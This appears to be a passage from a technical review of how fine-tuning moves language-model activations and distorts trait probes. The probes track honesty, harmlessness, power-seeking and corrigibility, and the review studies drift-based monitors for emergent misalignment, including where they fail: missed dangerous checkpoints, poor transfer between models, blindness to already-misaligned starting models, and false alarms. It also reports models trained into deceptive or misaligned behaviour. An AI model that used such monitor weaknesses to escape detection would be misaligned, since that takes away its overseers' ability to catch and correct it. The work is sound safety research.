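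Fine-tuning shifted the roles together, but it also spread them out in every fine-tuned model, including the two that did not become misaligned. After the common shift was subtracted, one direction still held 17% to 54% of the remaining energy, compared with 1% to 3% by chance. A shift alone would leave every difference between roles intact, along with any trait direction computed from those differences.

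Steering against the common shift reduced misalignment in the Qwen models but not in Llama, where the shift did not line up with the difference between aligned and misaligned activations. So the common shift may represent the trait in one model family but be mostly unrelated to it in another.

### Old features that fire in new patterns

Minder and colleagues cite two findings that predate today's chat models. A 2020 paper by Merchant and others on the language model BERT found that fine-tuning mostly affects the top layers. Other papers from 2020 and 2021 found that fine-tuned models stay very close to their pretrained versions in parameter space.

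More recent work uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that approximate an activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large fixed set. Each vector is called a feature and ideally stands for one concept, such as Python code. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Each autoencoder had 65,536 features and could use 100 at a time. They then applied each one, unchanged, to the chat version of the same model, much as one would apply a frozen probe.

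The variance that the autoencoder failed to explain rose by 7% to 8% between the base model on pretraining text and the chat model on chat conversations. Most of the increase came from the change of text, which added about 5% with the base model. Switching to the chat model added only another 2% to 3%.

To check whether near-identical activations in the two models could explain this result, Galichin and colleagues gave both models the same text. Depending on the layer, the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9 on 13% to 17% of tokens. Even on these tokens, the autoencoder's squared error was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the activations, so it captured much of what was new in the chat model.

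However, the two models often activated different features on these tokens. The number of features active in both models, divided by the number active in either, ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 active features per model, that is 18 to 67 shared features. Overlap is presumably higher on ordinary tokens, since the researchers selected tokens on which the activations diverged. They call this pattern feature drift, meaning that the features stay usable but the model activates them in different contexts or to different degrees.

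Refusal shows how this can affect a probe. Galichin and colleagues computed a refusal direction in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B as the difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. They then tried to rebuild it from the 64 autoencoder features that responded most strongly to harmful instructions, choosing the features once in the chat model and once in the base model. The rebuilt direction had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the original when they used the chat model's features and 0.34 when they used the base model's. The two sets shared only five features.

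Removing the first rebuilt direction from the chat model's activations cut the share of safe completions on harmful instructions from 100% to about 10%. Removing the second cut it only to about 70%. A probe built on the features that signal harmful requests in the base model would therefore miss most of the features that matter for refusal in the chat model. Some of the difference may come from formatting, because the base model has no chat template and the researchers had to format its instructions differently. Chat training also changes a model more than most adapters do.

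*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) found a similar contrast after much shorter training. Chopra fine-tuned all the weights of Gemma 3 1B, which has 26 layers, separately on four tasks, with 2,000 examples for each task except tool calling, which had 50. The table gives the cosine similarity between the original and fine-tuned models at the end of training, on held-out examples of the same task. "Features" are the outputs of an autoencoder trained on the original model.

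| Task | Activations, layer 7 | Features, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Maths problems | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Chopra concludes that the stable activations hide a substantial change. Some of the gap probably comes from the measures themselves. The autoencoder subtracts a fixed offset before computing the features, which can remove part of what the two activations have in common. Each feature also stays at zero until its input crosses a threshold, so a small change in the activation can switch it on or off. It is hard to tell whether 0.557 is low without a comparison, such as the effect of equally large random changes.

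Chopra also reports that training on maths and on logical inference disturbed features for computer code, though the counts are tiny, at five of 20 features in one case and four of ten in the other. The results on the shape of the drift are more useful here. Once the mean drift was subtracted, a single direction accounted for 68% to 89% of the remaining variance in layer 7, but only 17% to 33% in layer 22. So the input-specific part of the drift, too, is concentrated at first and spreads over more directions in deeper layers.

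### What similarity measures miss

If the cosine between $h$ and $h'$ is $\kappa$, the activation has moved by at least $\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}$ times its original length. Even a cosine of 0.96 means a change of at least 28%, so an activation of length 100 has moved at least 28 units. If honest and dishonest prompts differ by 10 units along the honesty direction, this drift could easily obscure the difference, depending on its direction.

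A few very large coordinates, which real transformers have, can also dominate the cosine. Suppose an activation changes from $(100, 3, 4)$ to $(100, 3, -4)$. The cosine between the two vectors is 0.997, but in the last two coordinates alone it is −0.28. Subtracting the original model's mean activation from both vectors first, or rescaling each coordinate to a common spread, reduces the problem. Cosine also ignores length, so it stays at 1 if every activation doubles.

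The angle between a trait direction computed before fine-tuning and one computed afterwards answers a different question, namely whether the model still represents the trait along the same line. It cannot detect a common shift. If fine-tuning adds $c$ to every activation, then

$$(\bar h^{+} + c) - (\bar h^{-} + c) = \bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}$$

and the angle is zero, although every reading has moved by $c \cdot d$. The angle also ignores how far apart the two means are. And it needs a baseline, since paraphrasing the prompts was enough to turn the directions of Nghiem and colleagues by roughly 28°, with no fine-tuning at all.

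Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares whole sets of activations. It starts by subtracting the mean activation within each model, a step that, as *MIPIC* (2026) notes in its definition, removes mean effects. For each model, it then makes a table of the dot products between all pairs of inputs. With $K$ and $L$ for the two tables,

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(KL)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(K^2)\,\operatorname{tr}(L^2)}}$$

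*Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) explains that this is essentially the cosine of the angle between the two tables. It runs from 0 to 1 and, according to *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025), does not depend on the overall magnitude of the activations. It is useful for checking whether two models group inputs in the same way, but it ignores several changes that would alter a frozen probe's reading.

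| Change to the activations | Cosine on the same input | Angle between old and new trait direction | CKA | Reading along the old direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same vector added to all | Usually falls | 0° | 1 | Moves by a constant |
| All doubled | 1 | 0° | 1 | Doubles |
| All rotated in the same way | Usually falls | Usually above 0° | 1 | Usually changes |
| Gap between trait and no trait halved | Barely changes | 0° | Barely changes | Classes move closer together |

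Large components dominate CKA even more than they dominate cosine similarity, because CKA squares the variance along each direction. If activations vary in 4,096 directions and one has 10 times the standard deviation of each of the others, its variance is 100 times as large. Its weight in $\operatorname{tr}(K^2)$ is then 10,000 times as large, so it contributes 71% of the total. If a trait occupying one of the other directions disappeared completely, CKA would still exceed 0.9999. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) also finds linear CKA sensitive to unequal scaling of features, and *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) attributes inflated scores in some brain regions to dominant components.

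CKA can also be too high when there are fewer inputs than coordinates, which is common (for example, a few hundred prompts and 4,096-dimensional activations). *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) shows that the standard version then indicates similarity between unrelated random data, while a debiased version does not. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) also warns of spurious similarity. However, Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) show in *Centered Kernel Distance* that no estimator of CKA is exactly unbiased. They propose a related distance that does have an unbiased estimator.

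The most direct way to check a trait probe after fine-tuning is to compare the drift along the probe's direction, $\Delta h \cdot d$, with the gap along that direction between inputs with and without the trait. High overall similarity between the representations before and after fine-tuning is not a substitute for this comparison.

### Limiting the drift

If the readable trace comes from uniform training data, varied data should weaken it. Minder and colleagues tested this by adding up to 80,000 samples of ordinary pretraining text to 40,000 documents about a false fact. Even 4,000 added samples weakened the trace substantially. With 40,000, no agent could still reliably identify the broad purpose of the training. With 80,000, steering along the difference vector barely increased the answers' similarity to the fine-tuning documents.

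Adding samples also made the models learn the false facts less well. This was most noticeable in the Llama model, whose trace had already fallen to the baseline with 4,000 added samples. In Qwen3 1.7B, some relevant tokens remained at every ratio. Training on fewer documents also weakened the trace, but again the models learned the facts less well. These tests measured whether the topic was readable, so they do not establish how much steadier a trait reading would be.

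Another approach is to penalize the fine-tuned model for departing from the original. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, did this while training probes to spot invented names, dates and citations. A linear probe on the unmodified Llama 3.1 8B reached an AUC of 0.8535. Training a LoRA adapter together with the probe raised this to 0.8938, but it also changed the model's answers. They therefore added a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the adapted model's next-token probabilities $\pi'$ are from the original probabilities $\pi$:

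$$D(\pi' \,\Vert\, \pi) = \sum_{v} \pi'(v)\,\log\frac{\pi'(v)}{\pi(v)}$$

The sum runs over all possible next tokens $v$, and the result is averaged over positions in the text. The training loss was $(1-\lambda)$ times the probe's loss plus $\lambda$ times this divergence.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Output divergence | Answers preferred to the original's | Score on MMLU, a knowledge test | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
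| Linear probe, no adapter | 0 | 50.0% | 70.9% | 0.8535 |
| Adapter, no penalty | 0.1048 | 35.9% | 63.4% | 0.8938 |
| Adapter, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 0.0506 | 32.5% | 67.6% | 0.8939 |
| Adapter, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.0046 | 52.8% | 71.2% | 0.8898 |

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the divergence fell by 96% and the AUC by only 0.004. The kind of penalty matters as well as its strength. When Obeso and colleagues replaced the divergence penalty with an ordinary next-token prediction loss at the same weight, the output divergence was 0.0610, about 13 times as high.

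The penalty suits this task because the adapter didn't need to change the model's answers. Fine-tuning for a new tone or skill is meant to change them, so the penalty would interfere with that training unless developers applied it only to unrelated prompts.

It also acts on outputs, while a trait probe reads activations. The adapter with $\lambda = 0.5$ kept 90% of its advantage over the plain linear probe, which comes from the adapter's changes to the activations. So the adapter still changed the activations in ways that made a large difference to a probe, even though the model's next-token probabilities stayed almost the same.

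## How one shift registers on several trait probes

When several trait probes read the same activations, a single shift usually changes all of their readings, because trait directions are not at right angles to one another. Suppose fine-tuning moves the average activation 5 units directly against the harmlessness direction, so that $c = -5\,d_{harm}$, and the cosine between the harmlessness and power-seeking directions is −0.4. The harmlessness reading falls by 5, and the power-seeking reading changes by

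$$c \cdot d_{power} = -5\,(d_{harm} \cdot d_{power}) = -5 \times (-0.4) = 2$$

Power-seeking appears to have risen by 2, although the activation moved only along the harmlessness direction. Someone reading only the power-seeking probe could not tell this from a move of 2 units along the power-seeking direction.

A cosine of −0.4 between two trait directions is realistic. The seven directions that Nghiem and colleagues extracted fall into two groups. Honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness and corrigibility have an average cosine with one another of 0.24 to 0.38, depending on the model. Their average cosine with the other three (power-seeking, sycophancy and confidence) ranges from −0.20 in Qwen to −0.45 in Gemma. The largest absolute cosine between any two directions is 0.66.

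Some of this overlap comes from the wording of the prompts. One system prompt used to represent the absence of power-seeking begins "You are fully corrigible and deferential to human oversight", so the power-seeking direction partly measures corrigibility by construction. Associations in ordinary text may explain more of the overlap. *PERSONA* (2026) reports a positive cosine between the directions for "nervous" and "careless", and suggests that descriptions of anxious people often mention lapses of attention. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) looked for five independent behaviors and found mostly one axis, which ran from asking the user to acting alone.

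How much trait directions overlap also depends on the method used to find them. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) used regression to predict scores on the "Big Five" personality traits from activations, and the resulting directions overlapped little. So overlap between two directions doesn't prove that the model itself links the two traits.

### The Gram matrix and whitening

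The Gram matrix $G$ lists the cosines between all pairs of directions, with $G_{ij} = d_i \cdot d_j$ and ones on the diagonal. If the drift is a mix of trait directions in amounts $a$, the readings change by $\Delta s = Ga$. Multiplying by the inverse of $G$ recovers the amounts. In the example,

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.4 \\ -0.4 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} -5 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -5 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

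which correctly assigns the whole shift to harmlessness.

Whitening multiplies by $G^{-1/2}$ instead, the matrix that gives $G^{-1}$ when applied twice. It turns $(-5, 2)$ into about $(-4.9, 1.0)$. Whitening treats the two traits alike, so it divides the overlap between them and doesn't assign the shift to either one. But the whitened changes have length 5, which is how far the activation moved, while the raw changes have length 5.4 because they count the overlap twice. Whitening is useful for studying many drifts at once because it removes the correlation that $G$ would create between the raw readings even if models drifted in random directions.

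Neither operation can show why the activation moved. Each applies the same matrix to generic drift and targeted change, so the result still contains both. If a model has really become less harmless and more power-seeking, the two changes remain correlated after whitening, as they should. The result also depends on which traits are in the set. Without the harmlessness probe, $G$ in the example is just 1, and the rise of 2 counts entirely as power-seeking.

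Another option is to make the directions orthogonal. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) did this for personality directions used to steer a model, and steering became much weaker. The researchers therefore orthogonalized only pairs with a cosine above 0.5. Orthogonalizing may harm a probe less than it harms steering, but it still changes the direction, and what it removes may be part of the trait.

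Orthogonality also depends on how one measures angles. *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (2024) describes an inner product meant to make unrelated concepts orthogonal by first rescaling the space using the covariance of the model's output vectors. This may be a better guide to which concepts the model treats as related. But it doesn't change how a shift registers on ordinary trait probes, because their readings are plain dot products.

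### Seven readings tracked through 84 fine-tuning runs

Nghiem and colleagues ran the largest study of how trait readings move together. They fine-tuned LLaMA 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B on seven datasets, with three random seeds each. Each run trained for two epochs (passes through the data) on 1,000 examples, with adapters only on the matrices that compute attention queries and values. They used four of the datasets to find patterns and fit a monitor (calibration) and kept the other three for testing.

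| Dataset | Use | What the completions contain |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Calibration | Code with deliberate security flaws |
| Jailbroken | Calibration | Mostly harmless answers, plus some that comply with harmful requests |
| Bad medical advice | Calibration | Plausible but harmful recommendations |
| GSM8K | Calibration | Ordinary solutions to maths problems |
| Evil numbers | Testing | Number sequences with negative associations |
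| Risky financial advice | Testing | High-risk recommendations |
| Subtle misinformation | Testing | Plausible but risky medical, legal and security advice |

They saved 13 checkpoints per run, which gives 624 for calibration and 468 for testing. With $\bar h^{(k)}$ for the average activation over the 115 neutral prompts at checkpoint $k$, and $\bar h^{(0)}$ for the same average before training, the drift vector is

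$$\Delta p^{(k)} = \frac{1}{\lVert \bar h^{(0)} \rVert}\big(\Delta s_1^{(k)}, \dots, \Delta s_7^{(k)}\big), \qquad \Delta s_t^{(k)} = \big(\bar h^{(k)} - \bar h^{(0)}\big)\cdot d_t$$

These seven numbers describe only the shared component $c$.

To measure behavior, the researchers asked the model 72 open-ended questions at every checkpoint and had GPT-4o grade the answers. They left out refusals, stray code and incoherent text. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of the remaining answers were misaligned, which means at least five answers if all 72 remain. Another grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the final checkpoints of all 36 test runs into the same two classes.

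### The main axis of drift

Nghiem and colleagues took the final drift vectors of the 48 calibration runs and applied principal component analysis, which finds the line along which a set of vectors varies most. This one axis held 78.6% of the variance. Moving one unit along it in the direction that training usually took changes the seven readings as follows:

| Trait | Change in reading |
|---|---|
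| Harmlessness | −0.60 |
| Helpfulness | −0.52 |
| Honesty | −0.30 |
| Corrigibility | −0.21 |
| Sycophancy | about +0.2 |
| Power-seeking | +0.31 |
| Confidence | +0.31 |

When a model's honesty reading drops, its harmlessness and helpfulness readings are worth checking too. If they have dropped about twice as far, the change follows the common pattern. A drop in honesty alone would be more unusual and would need a more specific explanation. These proportions are only a rough guide, because each model has a slightly different main axis. The cosine between a model's own axis and the pooled one was 0.96 for Gemma and 0.81 for Qwen.

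The axis changes little when it is built from different data. Leaving out any one calibration dataset gave an axis with a cosine similarity of at least 0.989 to the original. Adding the three test datasets gave a similarity of 0.992, and rebuilding the trait directions from paraphrased prompts gave 0.958.

It also changes little with how much the training can alter. The researchers trained adapters of rank 4, 16 and 128 on three datasets, and the pooled axes had a cosine of 0.98 between ranks 4 and 16 and 0.94 between ranks 16 and 128. Misaligned answers rose from 7% to 23% to 29% over the same ranks, so models that drift in nearly the same direction can differ fourfold in how often they give misaligned answers. Full fine-tuning also gave a similar direction, with a cosine of at least 0.91 between its drift and that of the matching LoRA run on the two harmful test datasets. Adding the full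 fine-tuning vectors to the calibration set turned the main axis by 8.5° and reduced its share of the variance to 69.3%.

### How much of the axis comes from overlapping directions

The signs in the table are the ones that overlap alone would produce. Push any activation against harmlessness, and the readings of the first group fall while those of the second rise. With seven directions and an average absolute cosine of 0.37, the figure for LLaMA, random drift would put at least

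$$\frac{1 + 6 \times 0.37}{7} \approx 46\%$$

of the variance on one axis. Nghiem and colleagues ran three tests to find out whether there was more to it than that. They whitened the readings and repeated the analysis. They replaced every run's drift with a random direction of the same length, 1,000 times over, and noted the share that the first axis exceeded in only 5% of these simulations. And they analyzed the drift in the full activation space, where the trait directions play no part.

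| | First axis, raw readings | First axis, whitened readings | Random drift, raw readings (95th percentile) | First axis, full space | Random drift, full space (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 84.6% | 67.2% | 68.1% | 50.2% | 12.8% |
| Mistral | 94.4% | 90.3% | 66.5% | 36.9% | 12.8% |
| Qwen | 91.9% | 89.0% | 64.0% | 55.4% | 21.7% |
| Gemma | 99.6% | 98.3% | 78.0% | 77.9% | 24.2% |
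| All four | 78.6% | 56.9% | 54.5% | – | – |

The axis passes all three tests, so fine-tuning runs have a preferred direction of drift, but the 78.6% figure exaggerates how strong this preference is. In the pooled readings, random drift can produce a share as high as 54.5%, and whitening reduces the observed share to 56.9%. Whitening made little difference in three of the four models when each was analyzed separately, so the pooled decline suggests that the models' drift directions are less alike once their trait overlaps are removed.

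Each model's figures also come from few runs. Twelve runs on four datasets may amount to little more than four independent observations, since repeated runs on one dataset probably drift in similar directions. The simulations give each run its own direction, so some of the gap between observed and random drift may only reflect agreement between seeds. For the same reason, the finding that five axes hold 97% or more of the drift in the full space isn't very informative.

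### Similar drift, different behavior

On LLaMA and Gemma, nearly every dataset moved the readings in the same direction, with a cosine of about 0.98 to the main axis. The one exception, evil numbers on Gemma, barely moved them. Ordinary maths training differed from harmful medical advice only in how far it moved the readings, so the direction of drift did not show whether training was harmful. Harmful and harmless training were easier to tell apart on Mistral and Qwen, where harmless training produced drift that was smaller and less aligned with the axis.

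Distance along the axis doesn't reliably indicate harm either. Nghiem and colleagues compare two LLaMA runs that both ended about 0.49 units along it. The model gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time after training on insecure code, which is below the danger line, and 29.2% of the time after training on subtle misinformation. The two runs had different profiles across the seven traits, but reducing each profile to one number hid the difference.

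"Harmless" here describes the data and doesn't guarantee the outcome. The evil-numbers dataset was meant to cause misalignment but didn't in these models under LoRA, while maths training pushed Mistral above the 6% line at nine checkpoints.

Kaplan (2026) independently applied the same code to a newer model and found the problem there too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions, once with correct answers and once with subtly harmful ones. Training on correct answers shifted the power-seeking reading, and the harmful content added a further shift about half as large. Roughly two-thirds of the before-and-after change in the harmful run was therefore generic drift. The model trained on correct answers was no more inclined than the original to seek resources or influence for itself. Kaplan calls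 the readings "sensitive but not specific".

Overlap between directions may explain part of this result. In an exploratory comparison with the model's step-by-step reasoning switched off, Kaplan found that training on correct advice had lowered refusals of harmful requests by 31 percentage points. If this lowered the harmlessness reading, the overlap would have raised the power-seeking reading even without any change in power-seeking. Random variation between runs is also large. On some traits, two runs with different seeds differed by up to about 20% of the shift due to harmful content, while drawing a different sample of test prompts changed the readings by only 1% to 3%.

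### The paired experiment

Nghiem and colleagues also ran a matched benign control, using another dataset about extreme sports. Its original completions are first-person stories that endorse reckless behavior. For the control, GPT-4o wrote a safety-conscious story for each prompt. The researchers sampled 1,000 prompts for each of three seeds. They trained each of the four models separately on the reckless stories and the safe ones, using the same recipe, for a total of 24 runs.

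They then applied the monitor they had already fitted to each model's calibration runs. The monitor predicts the rate of misaligned answers from the seven readings.

| Model | Misaligned after reckless stories | Misaligned after safe stories | Safe drift as a share of reckless drift | Predicted rate, reckless | Predicted rate, safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 26.4% | 0% | roughly 35% | 14.7% | 4.3% |
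| LLaMA | 22.2% | 0% | 72% | 16.3% | 3.4% |
| Gemma | 21.7% | 0% | roughly 30% | 16.3% | 0.6% |
| Qwen | 7.4% | 0.46% | 65% | 6.4% | 2.5% |

In LLaMA and Qwen, most of the distance the probe readings moved did not depend on reckless content in the training data. Training on reckless content and training on stories urging caution both moved the readings along the main axis. If the cautious stories moved them in the usual direction, they lowered the harmlessness reading even though the models trained on them gave almost no misaligned answers.

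The safe drift was 72% as long as the reckless drift in LLaMA and 65% as long in Qwen, but for the safe runs the monitor predicted only 21% of the reckless rate in LLaMA and 39% in Qwen. So the seven readings carry some information about the content of the training data beyond the size of the drift. The targeted change in LLaMA, which is the vector between the two drifts, must be at least 28% as long as the reckless drift, because the two drifts differ in length by that much.

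The predictions rank the two conditions correctly in every model, but they are poor estimates of the actual rates. Mistral gave misaligned answers 26.4% of the time, against a prediction of 14.7%. Qwen, the mildest case, was the hardest to detect. At the final checkpoint, the monitor flagged only one of its three reckless runs, although two were above the threshold. Over all 312 checkpoints, the monitor missed 6 of 96 dangerous ones and raised 2 false alarms on 216 safe ones. The six missed checkpoints had true rates between 6% and 8.4%, close to the threshold.

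The paired safe and reckless stories may also differ in style or length, because GPT-4o wrote the safe ones and the reckless ones come from an existing dataset. Other kinds of control run can help check for this.

### What seven readings add to one number

Nghiem and colleagues compared their monitor with simpler ones on the three test datasets. Some used only the position on the main axis or only the length of the activation drift in the full space. Another used a single persona vector for "evil", built from activations recorded while the model was writing evil or helpful responses. The table also shows which method turned each set of features into a predicted rate. Ridge regression takes a weighted sum of the features. Random forests and gradient boosting combine many decision trees, so they can respond to particular combinations of readings.

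| Features | Method | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False-positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | Random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Seven traits | Gradient boosting | 2.3% | 11.6% | 0.983 |
| Seven traits | Ridge | 16.6% | 21.1% | 0.936 |
| Position on main axis | Random forest | 18.9% | 4.8% | 0.939 |
| Length of drift | Random forest | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Evil persona vector | Ridge | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
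| Evil persona vector | Random forest | 14.7% | 8.4% | 0.932 |

With a random forest, the seven traits gave 5 false alarms on 251 safe checkpoints. The persona vector gave 64 with ridge regression, the method its calibration data favored. A single direction can evidently detect most dangerous runs, but it also responds to a lot of harmless drift.

How the features are combined matters as much as their number. With ridge regression, the seven traits did no better than the persona vector (an AUC of 0.936 against 0.939). They did better only when the method could use combinations and thresholds. The choice of random forest also makes the headline numbers look somewhat better. Gradient boosting had ranked checkpoints better in cross-validation on the calibration data (an AUC of 0.916 against 0.889), but its false-positive rate on the test data was almost six times as high as the random forest's.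 The researchers report all three methods.

The content of the directions makes a difference. A random forest using seven directions for qualities such as verbosity, humor and formality missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, compared with 43.9% for seven random directions.

The monitor doesn't need all seven traits. Using only the calibration data, the researchers removed one trait at a time until honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility remained. These three produced exactly as many misses and false alarms on the test data as the full set, and honesty alone missed 2.8% of dangerous checkpoints. Harmlessness, helpfulness and power-seeking, which the paper uses to characterize the main axis, together missed 29% (63 of 217), including every dangerous checkpoint from LLaMA. The traits that move most during fine-tuning are therefore not necessarily the ones that distinguish harmful training from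 harmless training.

The ranking of traits by usefulness was nearly unrelated between models, with a median rank correlation of 0.04, so we can't conclude that honesty is the trait that matters in general.

### Where the monitor fails

The monitor must be calibrated on data that includes misaligned runs. When Nghiem and colleagues withheld all three harmful-advice datasets from calibration but kept extreme sports, the monitor missed only 7.6% of the dangerous checkpoints in the advice runs. When they also withheld extreme sports, it missed 68%, including every dangerous checkpoint in Qwen, Gemma and LLaMA. The remaining calibration data contained no dangerous checkpoints for Qwen or Gemma and three for LLaMA. A developer who has only harmless runs can learn what ordinary drift looks like but cannot fit a monitor of this kind.

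Changing the training method affects the monitor's threshold more than its ranking of checkpoints. The monitor calibrated on LoRA still had an AUC of about 0.93 on full fine-tuning, but it missed 22% of dangerous checkpoints. Drift builds up over about 60 steps with LoRA but levels off within 10 under full fine-tuning, so its size no longer indicates how far the misalignment has progressed. Even paraphrasing the prompts used to derive the trait directions raised the miss rate from 1.8% to 8.8%, though the AUC barely changed.

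A random forest calibrated on the four smaller models transferred unpredictably to two models with 14 billion parameters. On Phi-4, it missed no dangerous checkpoints and had a false-positive rate of 7.4%. On Qwen 2.5, it missed every dangerous checkpoint, even though its calibration had included a smaller Qwen. Calibrating it on the larger Qwen's own runs reduced the miss rate to 16.4%.

Long harmless training causes false alarms. Over 626 steps on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, none of the four models became misaligned, but an alarm based only on position along the main axis flagged about 69% of the checkpoints. Adding the number of training steps as a feature, and a long harmless run to the calibration data, reduced the false-positive rate on Alpaca to zero for three models and 2.8% for Gemma. The revised alarm also caught every dangerous checkpoint in equally long runs on risky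 financial advice.

The monitor doesn't work if the starting model is already misaligned, because it measures drift from that model, and drift starts at zero however badly the model behaves. In these runs, the original monitor never raised an alarm at any threshold. A recalibrated version flagged every checkpoint at the lower thresholds. With the danger threshold at 20%, it missed 19% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 38% of safe ones.

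The monitor also doesn't usually give advance warning. Of the 24 test runs that became dangerous, four triggered their first alarm before misaligned answers passed 6%, 16 at the same checkpoint, and four later. LLaMA's runs on risky financial advice gave the most notice, an average of ten steps in runs of about 120. All five false alarms on the test data came from runs that later passed 6%. The researchers therefore recommend using the monitor, which takes little compute, to decide when to run the full behavioral test.

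## Benign fine-tuning runs as controls

A benign control is stronger evidence the more closely it resembles the run being tested, because any difference between the two runs other than the suspect content could also explain a difference in their probe readings.

### Four kinds of control

| Control | What it holds fixed | Explanation it removes |
|---|---|---|
| The untouched model | The test prompts and the probe | The reading was already unusual before training |
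| The same model trained on neutral data | Also the recipe, the format and the amount of data | Any fine-tuning of this kind moves the reading this far |
| Two models trained on random halves of one dataset | Everything but the particular examples and the seed | Any two training runs differ by this much |
| The same prompts with benign completions | Everything but the completions | The subject or the prompts moved the reading |

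Every comparison starts with the untouched model. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models for deception, and between 40% and 70% of the scored answers were deceptive before the researchers fine-tuned the models. A rate of 60% after fine-tuning could therefore mean an increase, a decrease or no change. But comparison with the untouched model can't identify what caused a change.

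Training on neutral data helps estimate what fine-tuning does by itself. But neutral data usually also differs from the real data in subject and tone. If the customer-service company ran its control on recipes and travel questions, it would not find out whether short, polite answers to complaints lower the honesty reading even when they are honest.

Two models fine-tuned on random halves of the same dataset are trained to do the same thing, so they differ only because of the particular examples, their order and the adapter's random starting values. If the real run differs from a benign control by no more than these two models differ from each other, there is no good evidence that the content of the data mattered.

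Keeping the prompts and replacing the completions comes closest to isolating the trait-relevant content. The company would keep its customers' messages and train a second model on candid answers to them. A control can also keep the completions and change the prompts, which changes what the completions imply about the assistant. For example, the collection from Domingues and colleagues includes a dataset in which the assistant writes the same insecure code as in the original emergent-misalignment experiment, but the user asks for it for an educational purpose.

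### What has to match

Drift usually grows with training, as it did in the LoRA runs by Nghiem and colleagues, so a control with fewer steps will underestimate it. Using the same number of examples doesn't guarantee the same amount of training, because the benign completions may be longer or shorter than the originals. For this reason, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) stopped every run after a fixed number of tokens when they compared six fine-tuning methods in *Objective Matters*.

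The learning rate affects the size of each step, and the adapter's scaling factor multiplies the learned update $BA$. This factor depends on the rank $r$, on $\alpha$, and on whether $\alpha$ is divided by $r$ or $\sqrt{r}$. Domingues and colleagues used a rank of 32 and $\alpha = 64$ and divided by $\sqrt{r}$, which multiplies $BA$ by 11.3. Dividing by $r$ would multiply it by only 2, so a control that copied only the rank and $\alpha$ could end up with a much weaker adapter.

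The same recipe can also have different effects on different models. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) trained models on 50 example answers at a time. One pass through the examples was enough to affect two Qwen models but had no measurable effect on Nemotron-3-Super-120B, which needed three passes. A control run on one model is therefore a poor guide to how another model will respond to the same training.

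Matching the format means using the same chat template and system prompt, and answers of similar length and style. The source of the answers also matters. In an early experiment, Hunter and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on answers that other models had generated without any instruction to show a trait. Llama's traits then shifted toward those of the model that had generated the answers. The correlation was 0.90 for answers from Qwen3-8B and 0.71 for answers from GPT-4.1 mini. For a Nemotron model it was 0.38, which is no better than chance.

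If human agents wrote the company's transcripts and a language model wrote the candid versions, the control could take on some of that model's traits. The company could have one language model rewrite both sets, but this might soften the evasive answers the company wants to investigate.

A random seed determines the starting values of the adapter's $A$ matrix and usually the order of the examples. Giving both runs the same seed removes these differences, but any single pair may be atypical. Given the variation between seeds that Kaplan found, estimating a small effect requires several pairs. Domingues and colleagues trained one pair for each model and dataset. They say in the main text that both runs had the same seed, but in an appendix they list the seed as one of the differences between the runs.

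### Training on nothing in particular

Hunter and colleagues trained each model to show one of 24 traits, such as power-seeking, sycophancy or caring about the user, and measured the changes in the other traits, which they call spillover. A language model scored the trained models' answers from 0 to 100 for each trait, so the results measure behaviour and can't show how far a probe would have moved.

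As a control, the researchers trained three copies of each of their three models on datasets built the same way but designed to elicit "nothing in particular". In Qwen3.5-9B, this neutral training moved traits about half as much as typical spillover.

The share was one half for the 24 traits overall, but between a fifth and a third for the three that the paper singles out. The changes in the table are in units of standard deviations, after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0 and 100.

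| Trait in Qwen3.5-9B | Average change after training on other traits | Change after neutral training |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to be sentient | +0.72 | +0.15 |
| Complies with harmful requests | +0.56 | +0.15 |
| Cares about the user | −0.99 | −0.34 |

Hunter and colleagues tested two ways to predict the spillover from a fine-tuning run without knowing which trait it targets. Assuming each trait would change as it had in the neutral runs gave a rank correlation of 0.34 with the observed spillover. Assuming each trait would change by its average over the runs for other traits gave 0.58. They call this average "drift", although it is a change in behaviour, not in activations. The best predictor overall was the result of the same training on other models, with a correlation of 0.71.

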